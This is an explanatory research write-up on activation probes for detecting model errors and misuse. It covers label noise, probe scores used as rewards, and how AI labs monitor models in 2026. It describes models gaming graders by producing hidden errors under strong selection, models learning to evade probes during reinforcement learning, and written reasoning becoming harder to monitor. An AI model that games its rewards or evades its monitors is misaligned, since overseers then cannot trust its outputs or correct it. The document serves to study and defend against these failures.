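| | True labels | Grader's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 2,070 |
| Share of wrong answers caught | 50% | 3% |
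| Share of alarms that are false | 66% | 57% |

Judged by the grader's labels, the probe looks almost useless at finding errors, but its alarms look more reliable than they are. Lowering the threshold until the probe caught half of the answers labelled wrong would raise the number of alarms from 149 to about 4,830, of which 98% would be false.

Checking the 149 alarms by hand would give the true share of false alarms. Estimating how many errors the probe misses is much harder, because only about one in 197 of the answers it doesn't flag is wrong.

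A second check can remove many false alarms. Suppose the same probe catches 80 errors with 680 false alarms, and a reviewer independently checks every flagged answer. If the reviewer misses 10% of errors (m = 0.10) and marks 20% of correct answers as wrong (f = 0.20), 72 real errors and 136 false alarms remain flagged. The benefit is smaller if the probe was trained on that reviewer's labels, because the two then share systematic errors.

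### A probe as a reward

A probe that detects errors can't necessarily correct them. Roy and colleagues added a multiple of the difference-of-means direction to the activations of seven models, at six strengths, and none of the wrong answers became right. They changed only one layer and one position, so a broader change might have worked. They also required an exact match with the reference, so a correct answer in a longer sentence would have counted as a failure.

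Researchers can instead use the probe's score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. This favours wrong answers that the grader would have accepted. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers has a similar effect and is easier to calculate.

Suppose 27% of a model's answers contain errors that the grader always catches, and 3% contain hidden errors that it always accepts. The grader also rejects a random 20% of right answers. A probe that perfectly predicts the chance of rejection gives hidden errors the lowest scores, because the grader never rejects them. Choosing the answer with the lowest score therefore selects a hidden error whenever there is one. The table assumes that each answer to a question is an independent draw from this mix.

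| Number of answers to choose from | Chosen answer is wrong | Grader marks the chosen answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 41% |
| 4 | 12% | 18% |
| 16 | 39% | 12% |
| 64 | 86% | 3% |

Using the probe to select answers helps a little at first, because it removes the errors the grader can catch. Strong selection makes the answers much worse while the grader's labels show steady improvement. Real cases should be less extreme, because many questions have no false answer that the grader would accept.

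Prasad and colleagues used hallucination probes to help compute rewards for training Gemma-3-12B-IT. They trained the probes to predict the labels that Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, gave to claims in long texts. When a probe flags a claim, Gemma keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two other probes, also trained on Gemini's verdicts, score the retractions and corrections, and these scores form part of the reward. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini directly.

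The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of this, 10 percentage points came from the model hallucinating less on its own, 35 came from putting the corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which made later claims more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Without the alarms and corrections, the trained model made about as many claims per text as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't improved by making fewer claims.

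A model trained against a probe might learn to change its activations so that the probe no longer detects its errors. To prevent this, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. After training, the probes selected good corrections about equally well using the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's, which suggests that the trained model hadn't learned to evade them.

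However, a frozen copy can't stop the model from learning to write false claims that the probe rates as true. Gemini counted the remaining hallucinations with the same prompts and tools that produced the training labels, so any false claim it wrongly accepts would be missing from that count. Prasad and colleagues also audited labels by hand, which should catch some of these mistakes.

*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) applies a similar penalty to three agents that plan searches, select evidence and write the answer. All three receive the same reward, which increases with the answer's F1 word overlap with a reference answer and decreases with its estimated hallucination risk. A frozen critic estimates this risk from activity in the model's attention heads (the parts that pass information between tokens). If the critic misses a false answer, the answer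 will usually still lose reward for not matching the reference. But F1 gives long answers lower scores even when they are correct, and many open-ended tasks have no reference answer.

### When models outperform their graders

As models improve, errors that graders can't see may become a larger share of the total. In the last example, the grader accepts 3 of every 30 wrong answers, a miss rate of 0.10. Suppose a better model makes a tenth as many visible errors but the same number of hidden ones. Then 2.7% of its answers contain visible errors and 3% contain hidden ones, so the miss rate rises to 3/5.7, or 0.53.

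If visible errors fell below 0.75% of answers, the miss rate m would exceed 0.80. With a false-alarm rate f of 0.20, m + f would then exceed 1, so a probe trained on these labels would tend to rank right answers as more suspicious than wrong ones.

Hidden errors may also decline as models improve, but probably more slowly. They probably include some of the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found were no less common in larger models.

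Better models also reveal more cases in which graders marked correct answers wrong, as GPT-6 Astra did on TheoPhysEval. Rewarding the model for matching the experts' uncorrected solutions would have trained it to reproduce the experts' mistakes.

### Monitoring in late 2026

AI companies already use activation probes for monitoring, mainly to find misuse or unwanted behaviour rather than wrong answers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond to what the system finds. According to the LessWrong post *Rogue AI agents: is surface level monitoring enough*, the probes check every token the model writes.

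Running a probe on every token creates many chances for a false alarm in each text. If each token in a harmless 1,000-token text had an independent 0.01% chance of triggering one, about 10% of such texts would have at least one. The percentage would be lower if false alarms cluster on neighbouring tokens, as they probably do.

Another LessWrong post, *AI safety at the frontier: paper highlights of January 2026*, compares systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind that use probes to detect misuse. Anthropic's probes read all layers and cover both the user's input and the model's output, while Google DeepMind's probes read one middle layer and cover only the input. In Google DeepMind's tests on cyberattacks, existing jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method. Neither system deals with models that learn to evade probes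 during reinforcement learning.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops. Reading a model's written reasoning may be one of the techniques that becomes less effective. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

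Lindsey argues that this makes the need for monitors that read activations more urgent. Anthropic already runs some in production, based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.
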